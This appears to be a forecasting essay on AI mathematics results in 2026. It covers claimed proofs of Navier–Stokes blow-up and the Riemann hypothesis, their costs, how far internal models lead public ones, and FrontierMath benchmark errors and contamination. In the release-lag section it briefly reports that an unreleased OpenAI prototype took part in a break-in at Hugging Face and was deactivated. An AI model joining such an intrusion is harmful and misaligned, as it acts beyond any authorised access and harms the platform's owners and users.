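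At least one of the ten problems didn't require an unreleased model. Soon after the announcement, users in ordinary chats got both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable to prove that non-sofic groups exist, according to a comment Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Mowshowitz argues that often the only obstacle to a result is that nobody has asked the right question. This is plausible, and the Jacobian counterexample supports it, but the later users had the advantage of knowing that the answer was yes and that a model could find a proof. Astra had neither piece of information, unless staff guessed the answer for it.

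### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes prize problem is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must continue to do so, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the speed can become infinite. In the proof, a smooth force pushes a fluid initially at rest, which forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as its speed grows without limit, although its energy stays finite. The official statement of the problem allows such a force.

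OpenAI began training the model on 28 August and described it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The effort began four days later, on 1 September. Training continued during the effort, and staff moved the agents to a newer checkpoint when one became available, so at least two versions of the model contributed to the proof.

People directed the search throughout, though OpenAI doesn't describe them as contributing mathematics. They gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem in which the fluid stays smooth, and others the versions in which it breaks down. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe an idealised fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, showing that such a fluid can break down without any outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave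 them the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. One of the groups guided this way found the proof.

The announcement also includes some of the attempts that didn't produce a solution. OpenAI tried every open Millennium Prize problem, six by Quanta Magazine's count, and announced a solution to one. One in six isn't a fair success rate, because staff took agents off the other five as soon as Navier–Stokes looked promising.

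GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, so the theorem is secure, but the written proof is less secure. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. Anyone who studies the written proof to learn how the model reasons may therefore be studying an argument that Lean never checked.

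#### The dispute over credit

OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It later realised the rumour was about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his and Alpöge's unpublished work. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool, which raised the question of whether a company's models can learn from a customer's unfinished research.

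OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. It acknowledged that the pair had solved their version of the problem first, and pointed out that its agents had solved a different version with a significantly different proof. The company thought it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule it out. Live Science reports that OpenAI also specifically denied that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could have influenced the model.

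Nobody outside OpenAI can check most of this. But even by the company's own account, the rumour encouraged staff to spend a great deal on problems they might otherwise have considered hopeless. A forecaster can credit the agents with the proof and still doubt that OpenAI would have looked for it that week without outside information.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution, which needs no outside force, on 20 November.

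### The October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence of the model's typical ability, because it covers hundreds of problems and the company disclosed how many it had tried. The model produced results on 372 of 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%, but some of these results are partial. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried.

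One of these solutions concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros, the inputs that make it equal zero, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the zeros have real part exactly 1/2, apart from a well-understood family. The model proved that none has real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had never before excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. The result implies that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8), whereas the full hypothesis gives roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^24, there are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes, and the two limits on the difference are about 10^21 and 10^12.

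Another result shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that the same is true for whole-number solutions. The new proof relies on two other results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed those results when Leech and colleagues wrote. An error in either could undermine the new proof too.

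Most of this work seems to have had very little human guidance. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single prompt to a single agent produced most of the results. The result on the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, so Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more computation than the others.

Only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, are counterexamples, which is some evidence against the view that AI is good at finding counterexamples but much weaker at proving general theorems. The earlier announcements could have supported that view, because the unit distance, Jacobian and Navier–Stokes results all came from constructing an example that behaves in an unexpected way, as did several of the August results.

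Checking has been slower. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) counts 300 manuscripts with Lean proofs out of 719. This 42% is a share of manuscripts, and several manuscripts can concern one problem. A sign error caused the three withdrawals. Five weeks later, according to Torres, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the recommended checks on many of the Lean proofs. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning only for the ten results that came with prompts.

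An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI helped assemble asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it needs such tests to develop tools for mathematics and science. Mathematicians have good reasons to dislike proofs from a system they cannot examine, but if the companies agreed, forecasters would lose one of their few sources of information about unreleased models.

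### The Riemann hypothesis

Axios' *AI is changing math* reports that in August, Anthropic staff told an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and, after a first run failed, to "believe in yourself". Claude coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy it, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. Two mathematicians at the company validated the proof, two outside experts examined the paper, and Claude also wrote the proof in Lean. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

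On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, and of a generalisation, found in collaboration with Claude. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean rather than an ordinary paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis as the library already stated it, so Alpöge could not have adjusted the statement to make the proof easier.

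*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker also accepted the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, which also passed. People are taking longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein used several AI models to write a 265-page guide for human readers, but the guide still relies on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove.

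It is unclear which Claude model Alpöge used. Torres and Rubinstein both credit Claude without naming a version or saying whether it was public. As an Anthropic employee, Alpöge may well have had access to unreleased models, and he could have used several versions over months of work. If the model was public, outside experts may already be able to do similar work, but if it was unreleased, the proof is evidence of how far ahead Anthropic's internal models are. The discovery may also predate the announcement, since Alpöge said that the timing of the announcement was "subject to a constraint to respect", which had come up in discussions with Anthropic's leaders.

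Alpöge's own contribution was large. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician and guided it extensively over several months. Nobody can be sure of that without repeating the attempt with less help. But the result clearly differs from those obtained with single prompts in October, and a forecaster should treat it as evidence of what Claude can do with an expert of his calibre.

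The choice of problem makes this result more informative than the earlier announcements, for which laboratories could have been picking out famous problems that happened to suit AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a good reply to that suspicion from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. AI did not prove it at the first attempt, though. Claude had failed in August, and the hypothesis was among the prize problems that OpenAI's agents attempted in September. A forecaster who had taken those failures as a sign that the problem was years out of reach would have been wrong within three months.

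### Optimisation and invariant subspaces

OpenAI released AI solutions to two more problems on 24 November. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls them the two big open problems in optimisation. One concerns linear programming, finding the best value of a quantity under constraints, such as the cheapest diet that provides enough of each nutrient. The new algorithm is efficient, and the number of arithmetic steps it needs does not depend on how many digits the numbers have.

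The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and the proof has been checked in Lean. The constraints in a linear programme define a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, and the conjecture was that a fairly short path along the edges connects any two corners. The standard simplex method moves from corner to corner along these edges. Because some shapes have corners that are very far apart along the edges, no version of the method can be fast from every starting corner, so the new algorithm cannot simply be a better rule for choosing which edge to follow.

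Anthropic's solution to the invariant subspace problem followed on 2 December. Its origin is clearer than the Riemann proof's. According to Go Check Yourself, Anthropic credited an internal Claude research model and said that its own researchers had read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. The Lean proof has only 3,753 lines, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a walkthrough for human readers.

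Two preprints from 2023 had claimed the opposite answer. One was by Enflo, who had earlier settled the Banach-space version. The Lean proof shows that both are wrong.

### Costs and failed attempts

OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten August solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the public price of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's wording makes this the total, or about $200 per problem, although Willison read it as the cost of each solution. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars". The agents produced about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems they attempted, which Willison prices at $15 million using the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for 130 billion of them, or $6.5 million at that rate. That is more than 30,000 times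 the average for the August solutions, although the two figures use the prices of different models and neither is what OpenAI paid.

The $2,000 also excludes the cost of failed attempts. Terence Tao has criticised evidence that consists only of successes, and Willison asked at the time how many problems OpenAI had paid to attempt without solving. According to a rumour that theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated on the social network Mathstodon, the team tried about 500 problems to get its ten results. If that is true and each failure cost as much as a success, the total was about $100,000, or $10,000 per published result. The success rate would be 2%, or higher if OpenAI solved other problems that it left out of what it called "a selection".

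The same calculation works for October, using the rough estimate by Leech and colleagues of $100 to $1,000 per result.

| Effort | Problems attempted | Cost per result, successes only | Cost per result, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 500 (rumoured) | $200 | $10,000 |
| September | Six prize problems and a few others | $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes | $15 million for the whole effort |
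| October | About 4,000 | $100 to $1,000 | $1,100 to $11,000 |

On these assumptions, the October release cost between $400,000 and $4 million in total, so it may not have been much cheaper than Navier–Stokes. The true figures for August and October could be higher, because a model can stop when it finds a proof but may keep working on a problem it cannot solve until its budget runs out. Costs should fall, however. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI called the Navier–Stokes effort a "very expensive process" but added that AI tends to become cheaper to run as companies improve its efficiency.

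## How far internal models run ahead of public ones

OpenAI released Astra to customers about five weeks after announcing its August results. The models behind its earlier results are harder to trace, because OpenAI did not say which product, if any, they would become.

### Release lags since 2024

The lags below run from each announcement to the day paying customers could use the model. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview allows a comparison with another company.

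| Model | Announcement | First limited access | Public access | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | Safety testers could apply from 20 December | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model | 19 July 2025 | None announced | No matching release | Unknown |
| First Proof model | 14 February 2026 | None announced | No matching release | Unknown |
| Unit distance model | 20 May 2026 | None announced | No matching release | Unknown, but at least nine weeks |
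| Astra | 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 September 2026 | 34 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Claude Fable 5 | 63 days |

The three known lags average 71 days, which is probably too short a forecast for the next announcement. A model enters the average only once it is public, so the slowest models are the most likely to be missing. OpenAI paused internal use of the unit distance model over safety failures, and Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that only limited internal use had resumed by 22 July. By then, the model's lag was already longer than Astra's would be.

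The 117-day lag for o3 is probably also too short as a measure of how long customers waited for the announced ability. Epoch AI's table of models lists the same two dates, but in Epoch's own test the April model scored far below what OpenAI had announced in December.

It is hard to tell from dates alone how far the First Proof model was ahead of public ones. OpenAI wrote in February that it looked forward to offering the new capabilities in "future public models", without naming any. It released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, 19 days after posting its proofs. A model that was still training in mid-February could have been ready by then, but OpenAI was training and testing several models, so the close dates are only weak evidence that GPT-5.4 was the First Proof model. Astra later passed seven of ten new First Proof problems. If no public model matched the February one until Astra came out, the lag was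 more than six months.

### Matching by model and by capability

A forecaster can measure the lag between internal and public models in two ways. Matching by model means following one model, or its direct successor, until the company releases it. This measures how long the company takes to turn a model into a product, but it doesn't work for a prototype that the company never releases. Matching by capability means waiting until the public can get the same result from any model, including a competitor's.

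The two ways of measuring the lead give very different answers for the 2025 Olympiad. GPT-5 came out 19 days after OpenAI's announcement but lacked the new techniques, so matching by model gives no date.

The earliest public model with a reported gold-level result is Gemini 2.5 Pro, run in a scaffold. Google released its June version on 17 June, a month before the contest. By this standard the lag was negative, because the public had the necessary model before OpenAI's announcement.

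This count is generous. With a simpler procedure the same model fully solved only one problem, so a customer who pasted in the exam in July would not have got a gold-medal score. Much of the ability came from the scaffold, which somebody still had to build. The wait for a model that reaches gold without a scaffold was longer, at least eight weeks for Google's subscribers.

Astra's lag also depends on whether it is measured by capability or by the model's release. Astra took 34 days to reach customers. But soon after OpenAI announced that non-sofic groups exist, users got two public models to prove the same result, so the capability lag for that problem was close to zero. Forecasters should measure lag by release when predicting a company's next product, and by capability when predicting what the public will be able to do. In the second case they should also state how much scaffolding and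 computation they allow.

### What the release lag leaves out

The internal lead is how far a laboratory's best internal model is ahead of its best public one. It can be large even when the release lag is zero. OpenAI announced and released GPT-4 on the same day in March 2023, but had finished pre-training it about seven months earlier, according to Buck and Anders's *How useful is the information you get*. The paper also says that OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months. That period starts in November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, so it probably reflects the age of the method more than how long OpenAI held back a finished model.

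Companies have also used or demonstrated more recent models before announcing them. Anthropic's staff had been widely using an early version of Mythos Preview for 42 days when the company announced it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Smuggled the Announcement of Astra, Its Next AI Model* repeats a report in The Information that Altman was demonstrating Astra to federal officials in Washington in the week before the August results. OpenAI then revealed the model in the third paragraph of a post about mathematics. The release lag depends on when a company chooses to mention a model, even if the public release date stays the same.

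Internal models remain ahead even on the day a public model is released. OpenAI began training its stronger Navier–Stokes model six days before it started releasing Astra, and Willison wrote about the new model's result within a week of Astra's launch.

Suppose a laboratory's best internal model improves by one ECI point a month, and every three months the company releases the model it had two months earlier. The public model is two points behind the internal one on release day and five points behind just before the next release. Measuring the internal model's lead only on release days would therefore always give its smallest value.

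Some internal models are never released. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a pre-release model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, then its best public model, had taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI later described the model as a research prototype "never intended for public release" and said it had deactivated it. Such a model adds to the internal lead while it is running, but it has no release date from which to measure a lag.

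#### When a release counts as public

Limited access also makes it uncertain when the lag ends. OpenAI's launch announcement of 3 September, *GPT-6 Astra*, says access would begin with "a limited set of organizations", but it also quotes companies that had already tested the model, including the law-software company Harvey, which had tried it on legal tasks. The first outside access was therefore earlier than the official date.

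Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Business customers and subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month began getting Astra a day after the launch. According to Notebookcheck, Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, got access the same day, but only in OpenAI's Work and Codex products. In the ordinary chat window, their best model was still GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecasting question about when "ChatGPT users" would get Astra could therefore have resolved differently depending on which product its author meant.

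These distinctions change Astra's lag by only a few days, but they matter much more for Mythos Preview. A forecasting question that counts partner access would have resolved in April, while one that requires public access would have resolved in June.

The public may not get all of a released model's abilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that OpenAI gave Astra's full cybersecurity abilities only to a small group that included the US government and operators of critical infrastructure. This restriction probably matters little to mathematicians, but a forecaster measuring the internal lead across all subjects would have to count those abilities as still unreleased.

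### Estimates of the lead

Buck and Anders, writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated how much insiders know that outsiders do not. They compared taking a job at a leading AI company with having a crystal ball that shows what an outsider will know some months from now. Their median guess was that the job was worth 2.5 months of foresight, close to the median view of the company employees they asked.

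The 2.5-month estimate is about information useful for making AI go well, not how far ahead internal models are. Buck and Anders thought the most valuable private information concerned how companies train models to behave safely, with knowledge of capabilities second. Their outsider is a well-connected researcher who hears rumours and talks to company staff, so a forecaster who relies on press releases would gain more from the job.

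Insiders also miss things. Each mainly knows one company's secrets. The success of ChatGPT surprised even people who had worked on it, and many employees of American AI companies did not foresee how good the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would be.

Buck and Anders doubt that employees now learn about capabilities much sooner than everyone else, because companies publish results quickly. Mythos Preview only partly fits this view. Anthropic's staff were using it 105 days before the public could use a model of the same class, but its test results became public after the first 42 days. Knowing what a model can do may be nearly as useful to a forecaster as having access to it, but a company that uses the model to speed up its own research benefits from all 105 days.

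The lead in ability is harder to express as one number because it depends on the test. Between the August announcement and Astra's release, OpenAI's lead was at least the difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the internal version of Astra was about as good as the released one. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, against 22.4% for Sol. On a broad index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, however, the two models were almost level, at 61.2 and 60.9.

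Epoch AI's data cover public models much better than internal ones. The AI co-mathematician, a Google DeepMind system that Epoch AI marks as unreleased, has no ECI score in the table. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* compares open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Since January 2026, the best open models have been four months behind on average. Epoch AI cautions that laboratories do not always release their most capable models, so the real gap is probably larger. If internal models were three months ahead of the best public ones, open models would be about seven months behind the best internal models.

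The same comparison shows that a gap in points does not convert reliably into months. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, more than twice the four-month lag. This may be partly because the lag measures how long open models took to catch up, and they have not yet caught up with the newest closed models. A forecaster who hears that a laboratory is "8 points ahead" should therefore not assume that public models will catch up in four months.

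### Whether the lead is growing

The argument that the lead widened in 2026 relies mainly on safety delays. Six days after announcing Astra's mathematical results, OpenAI said it was slowing the model's release because of its hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns. According to Forlini, OpenAI later told reporters that the release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks", partly because it paused work after the Hugging Face incident and partly because it did extra safety work. Anthropic had already held back Mythos Preview in April. If each new model is more dangerous than the last, companies may need longer to make it safe enough to release, while their internal research continues.

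Buck and Anders expected the opposite in the near term. OpenAI could hold back GPT-4 for seven months because it had little competition, but a company that waited that long now would risk losing customers to a rival. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models the same week Astra launched.

The known release lags support Buck and Anders: 117 days for o3, 63 for Mythos Preview and 34 for Astra, even with a safety delay. Buck and Anders wrote before Fable 5 came out, when Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos itself, so they did not have the two 2026 lags as evidence. Three models from two companies are too few to establish a trend, and the models with no known release could reverse it. The safest conclusion is that the wait for a finished model has not grown to anything like GPT-4's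 seven months.

The lead in ability can grow even if the lead in time does not. If the lead stays at three months while progress speeds up from one ECI point a month to three, the gap grows from three points to nine. The public would wait no longer than before, but each release would bring a larger jump, and just before it outsiders would underestimate the best AI by more. With the same speedup, even a lead that fell from three months to two would double in points, from three to six. People who say the lead is widening and people who say competition keeps it to a few months can therefore both be right.

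Buck and Anders also describe how the lead, measured in months, could grow. A company whose AI was speeding up its own research might get so far ahead that it could compete by selling weaker models and keep its strongest one for research. September's cluster of launches suggests that no company felt secure enough to do this yet, though a company could release a strong model and still keep a stronger one for research.

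### Other evidence of internal models

System cards contain some of the best information about internal use. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview gave the date when staff got wide access, which outsiders need to calculate the 105 days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an initial period of restricted internal use before staff could use Astra more widely as a coding agent, but doesn't give the length of that period. OpenAI's March system card, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, also has a section on internal deployment. Companies usually publish these cards at launch, so forecasters can use them to measure past leads but not the current one.

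Outside testers see models before the public does. Epoch AI's table contains pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, and the ARC Prize Foundation and Epoch AI both supplied comments for Astra's launch announcement. The foundation's Greg Kamradt called Astra the best model it had ever tested. But the public saw these comments only when OpenAI published them. Early testing makes a launch-day claim more trustworthy but gives forecasters little advance warning.

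Outsiders sometimes get that warning by accident. *OpenAI Accidentally Leaks GPT-5.4 (And We Tested It)* (Noles, 2026) describes an error message in Codex that named the model three days before its release. The name showed that the model existed, but almost nothing about its ability. The Hugging Face disclosure was more informative, because it revealed both that OpenAI had a prototype stronger than Sol and what the prototype could do. Outsiders might never have heard of the prototype without the break-in.

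California's SB 53 now requires companies to report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risks from models they use internally, according to Buck and Anders. Officials could learn about a dangerous model from these reports before its launch. The reports are less useful to forecasters, who see only what the state or the company makes public, and a report on catastrophic risks may contain nothing about mathematics. Buck and Anders regard the law as a weak version of the "radical transparency" proposed by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. They think the political will for the full version is missing, but that intermediate rules could give outsiders some of the private information they want.

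## What benchmarks with known answers show

Outsiders cannot directly measure a laboratory's internal lead, so they usually forecast AI progress in mathematics from the scores of models they can test. The main benchmark for hard problems is FrontierMath, on which the public o3 scored far below the result OpenAI had announced. In November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues found that none of six leading models could solve more than 2% of its problems. In September 2026, a model correctly answered every private problem in the hardest tier.

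Progress between those dates was very fast, but the published scores don't reliably show when it happened. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in June 2026, so a forecaster who compares scores from before and after that revision will see a jump that is mostly due to the revision itself.

### How FrontierMath works

FrontierMath's unpublished problems come in four tiers of difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), each Tier 4 problem resulted from several weeks of research by a professor or postdoctoral researcher. The current version has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. Twelve of these are public examples, which leaves 285 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 41 in Tier 4 for scoring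 models.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the model can reason at length and run Python code, then submits a small program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point, with no credit for partial progress. The model can use at most a million tokens (the short pieces of text it reads and writes) on each problem. Once it reaches 660,000, it must answer in its next message.

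This fixed budget makes the scores easier to compare than laboratories' announcements, but test conditions have varied. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that the token limit rose tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly exceeding it. Epoch AI also tested some expensive models by hand on the companies' websites, where the models could search the web. Technical faults have lowered some scores too. In the July 2025 test of Grok 4 on Tier 4, network errors or timeouts affected 8 of the 48 problems and usually counted as wrong answers.

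### Scores on the hardest tier

The dates below are for each model's first score. Testers later ran some of the older models on the corrected problems.

| Date | Model | Original Tier 4 | Corrected Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 19.5% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | – |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 58.5% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 40% | 78.0% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 87.8% |
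| Summer 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 83.0% |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 100% |

Each problem is worth about two percentage points, so Fable 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by only two problems. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), which copies Epoch AI's data, reports the perfect score. Tier 4 is now saturated, meaning the best scores are too close to the maximum to separate the strongest models. A model with a perfect score could still fail on similar problems. One that failed 1 in 14 would get all 41 right about 5% of the time.

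The tier is still useful for tracking weaker models. LLM Reference lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 78% in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 56% in September and the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 39% in July. Forecasters can use the tier to see how quickly other companies catch up, but it can no longer show how far ahead the leader is.

### What the audit changed

Epoch AI had some warning that the answer key was unreliable. In January 2026 it found faults in two Tier 4 problems and adjusted several models' scores. It also found a mistake in one of the public examples. Several models had been giving the right answer to that question as printed.

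In May, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the figure rose to 42%. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4.

Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the original Tier 4 and 72.5% on the corrected version. Because the model was the same, the 37-point rise reflects the corrections rather than progress in AI.

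However, the corrections may not explain the whole rise. GPT-5.5 Pro, the more expensive version, went from 19 correct answers out of 48 to 32 out of 41. That is 13 more, but Epoch AI had corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems, so at least one of the new correct answers must have come from luck or different settings.

By a rough calculation, faulty problems account for about two thirds of GPT-5.5 Pro's rise from 40% to 78% on Tier 4, and the rest could be chance. The calculation assumes that all 19 of the problems Epoch AI corrected or removed were private, which leaves 29 sound problems out of the original 48 private ones. It also assumes that a model could score only on those 29, and would do equally well on the others once they were repaired. A model's corrected score should then be its original number of correct answers divided by 29, which gives 21% for GPT-5 Pro, 62% for GPT-5.4 Pro and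 66% for GPT-5.5 Pro. The first two are close to the measured scores of 19.5% and 58.5% (the latter from The Aggregate Digest, 2026).

Better models explain most of the increase over the whole period. Astra's score on the corrected problems is 85 points above GPT-5 Pro's score on the original ones, and 78 points above GPT-5 Pro's score on the corrected ones. But around the change of version, the corrections explain most of the increase. The published record rose from 40% in April to 88% in June, but GPT-5.5 Pro scores 78% on the corrected problems, so Fable 5 improved on it by only about 10 points, or four problems.

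The faulty problems also hid progress in the spring. GPT-5.5 Pro solved eight more problems than GPT-5.4 Pro on the corrected set, though some of that gap may be luck. On the original set it solved only one more, so a forecaster could reasonably have concluded that progress was stalling. A model loses a point to a wrong answer key only when it finds the right answer, so wrong keys lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones.

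### A misleading limit

In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to estimate how much of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), it ran GPT-5 on Tiers 1 to 3 of the benchmark 32 times. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. The gains shrank as runs were added, and going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5 percentage points. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another hundred tries at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them.

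Across all runs, at least one model solved 165 of the 290 private problems (57%). Epoch AI estimated that unlimited further runs might raise this to 70%, but acknowledged that the estimate was partly guesswork. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, it concluded that about 20% were sound but that the models probably could not solve them.

The audit undermines that conclusion. Epoch AI eventually corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers. Between 162 and 172 of the 290 private problems were therefore sound, depending on how many of the ten public examples were among the 128. By October 2025, models already had credit for 165.

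Models may therefore have solved nearly every sound problem at least once. They probably missed a few, because some of the 165 may have been faulty problems on which a model made the same mistake as the author, or on which the error didn't affect the answer. But much of the models' apparent limit came from errors in the answer key. Most of the ten problems that GPT-5 failed a hundred more times were probably faulty, and more tries at those wouldn't have helped.

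Epoch AI had also projected that a model would score 70% on these tiers in the first half of 2026. That was almost impossible on the original problems without matching the benchmark's wrong answers. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on them in March, but 82.5% on the corrected problems, according to The Aggregate Digest. The projection was right about the models' ability, but a forecasting question that mentioned only "FrontierMath" could have resolved either way, depending on the version used. Forecasters should name the version in the question and say how the question will resolve if the organisers correct the benchmark.

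### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, already controversial after the o3 announcement, means its models may score well because they trained on the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, for the original version of the benchmark, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 problems, with solutions, and Epoch AI held out the other 20.

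If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the problems OpenAI had access to. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on those problems, solving 7 of the 28 accessible ones (25%) and 11 of the 20 held-out ones (55%). If its 18 solutions had been spread at random among the 48 problems, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen about 7% of the time, so Epoch AI was right not to call the difference statistically significant.

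Earlier models had the same pattern. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the accessible problems and 50% of the held-out ones. Of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved in two runs, five were held out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The three results are not independent, because later models mostly solve the problems that earlier ones solved, plus a few more.

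The held-out problems may have been easier, or their answer key may have had fewer errors, since all three comparisons took place before the audit. Either difference could hide a real advantage from access. A better check would compare OpenAI's models with those of a company that had seen none of the problems. If that company's models also did much better on the held-out set, the set is probably easier.

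In Tiers 1 to 3, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 52% of them and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld. This difference could also easily be due to chance. The withheld group had only 53 problems, so the results are compatible with no advantage or with one of nearly 25 points. OpenAI also had the questions in that group, so it could have worked out its own answers.

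OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has no access to the private problems, but its Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark in June with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 95% on Tier 4. Access might have added a few points to OpenAI's scores, but Anthropic's models did very well without it, and the rise since 2025 would look much the same without OpenAI's models.

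### Correct answers without proofs

FrontierMath checks only the final answer, and models sometimes find it in a way the problem's author didn't intend. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to get a certain Tier 4 problem right, and a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI suggests that the model skipped much of the work by finding a 2011 preprint the problem's author didn't know about. Jay Pantone, who wrote two other problems, considered the models' solutions to them valid but noticed that both used numerical shortcuts.

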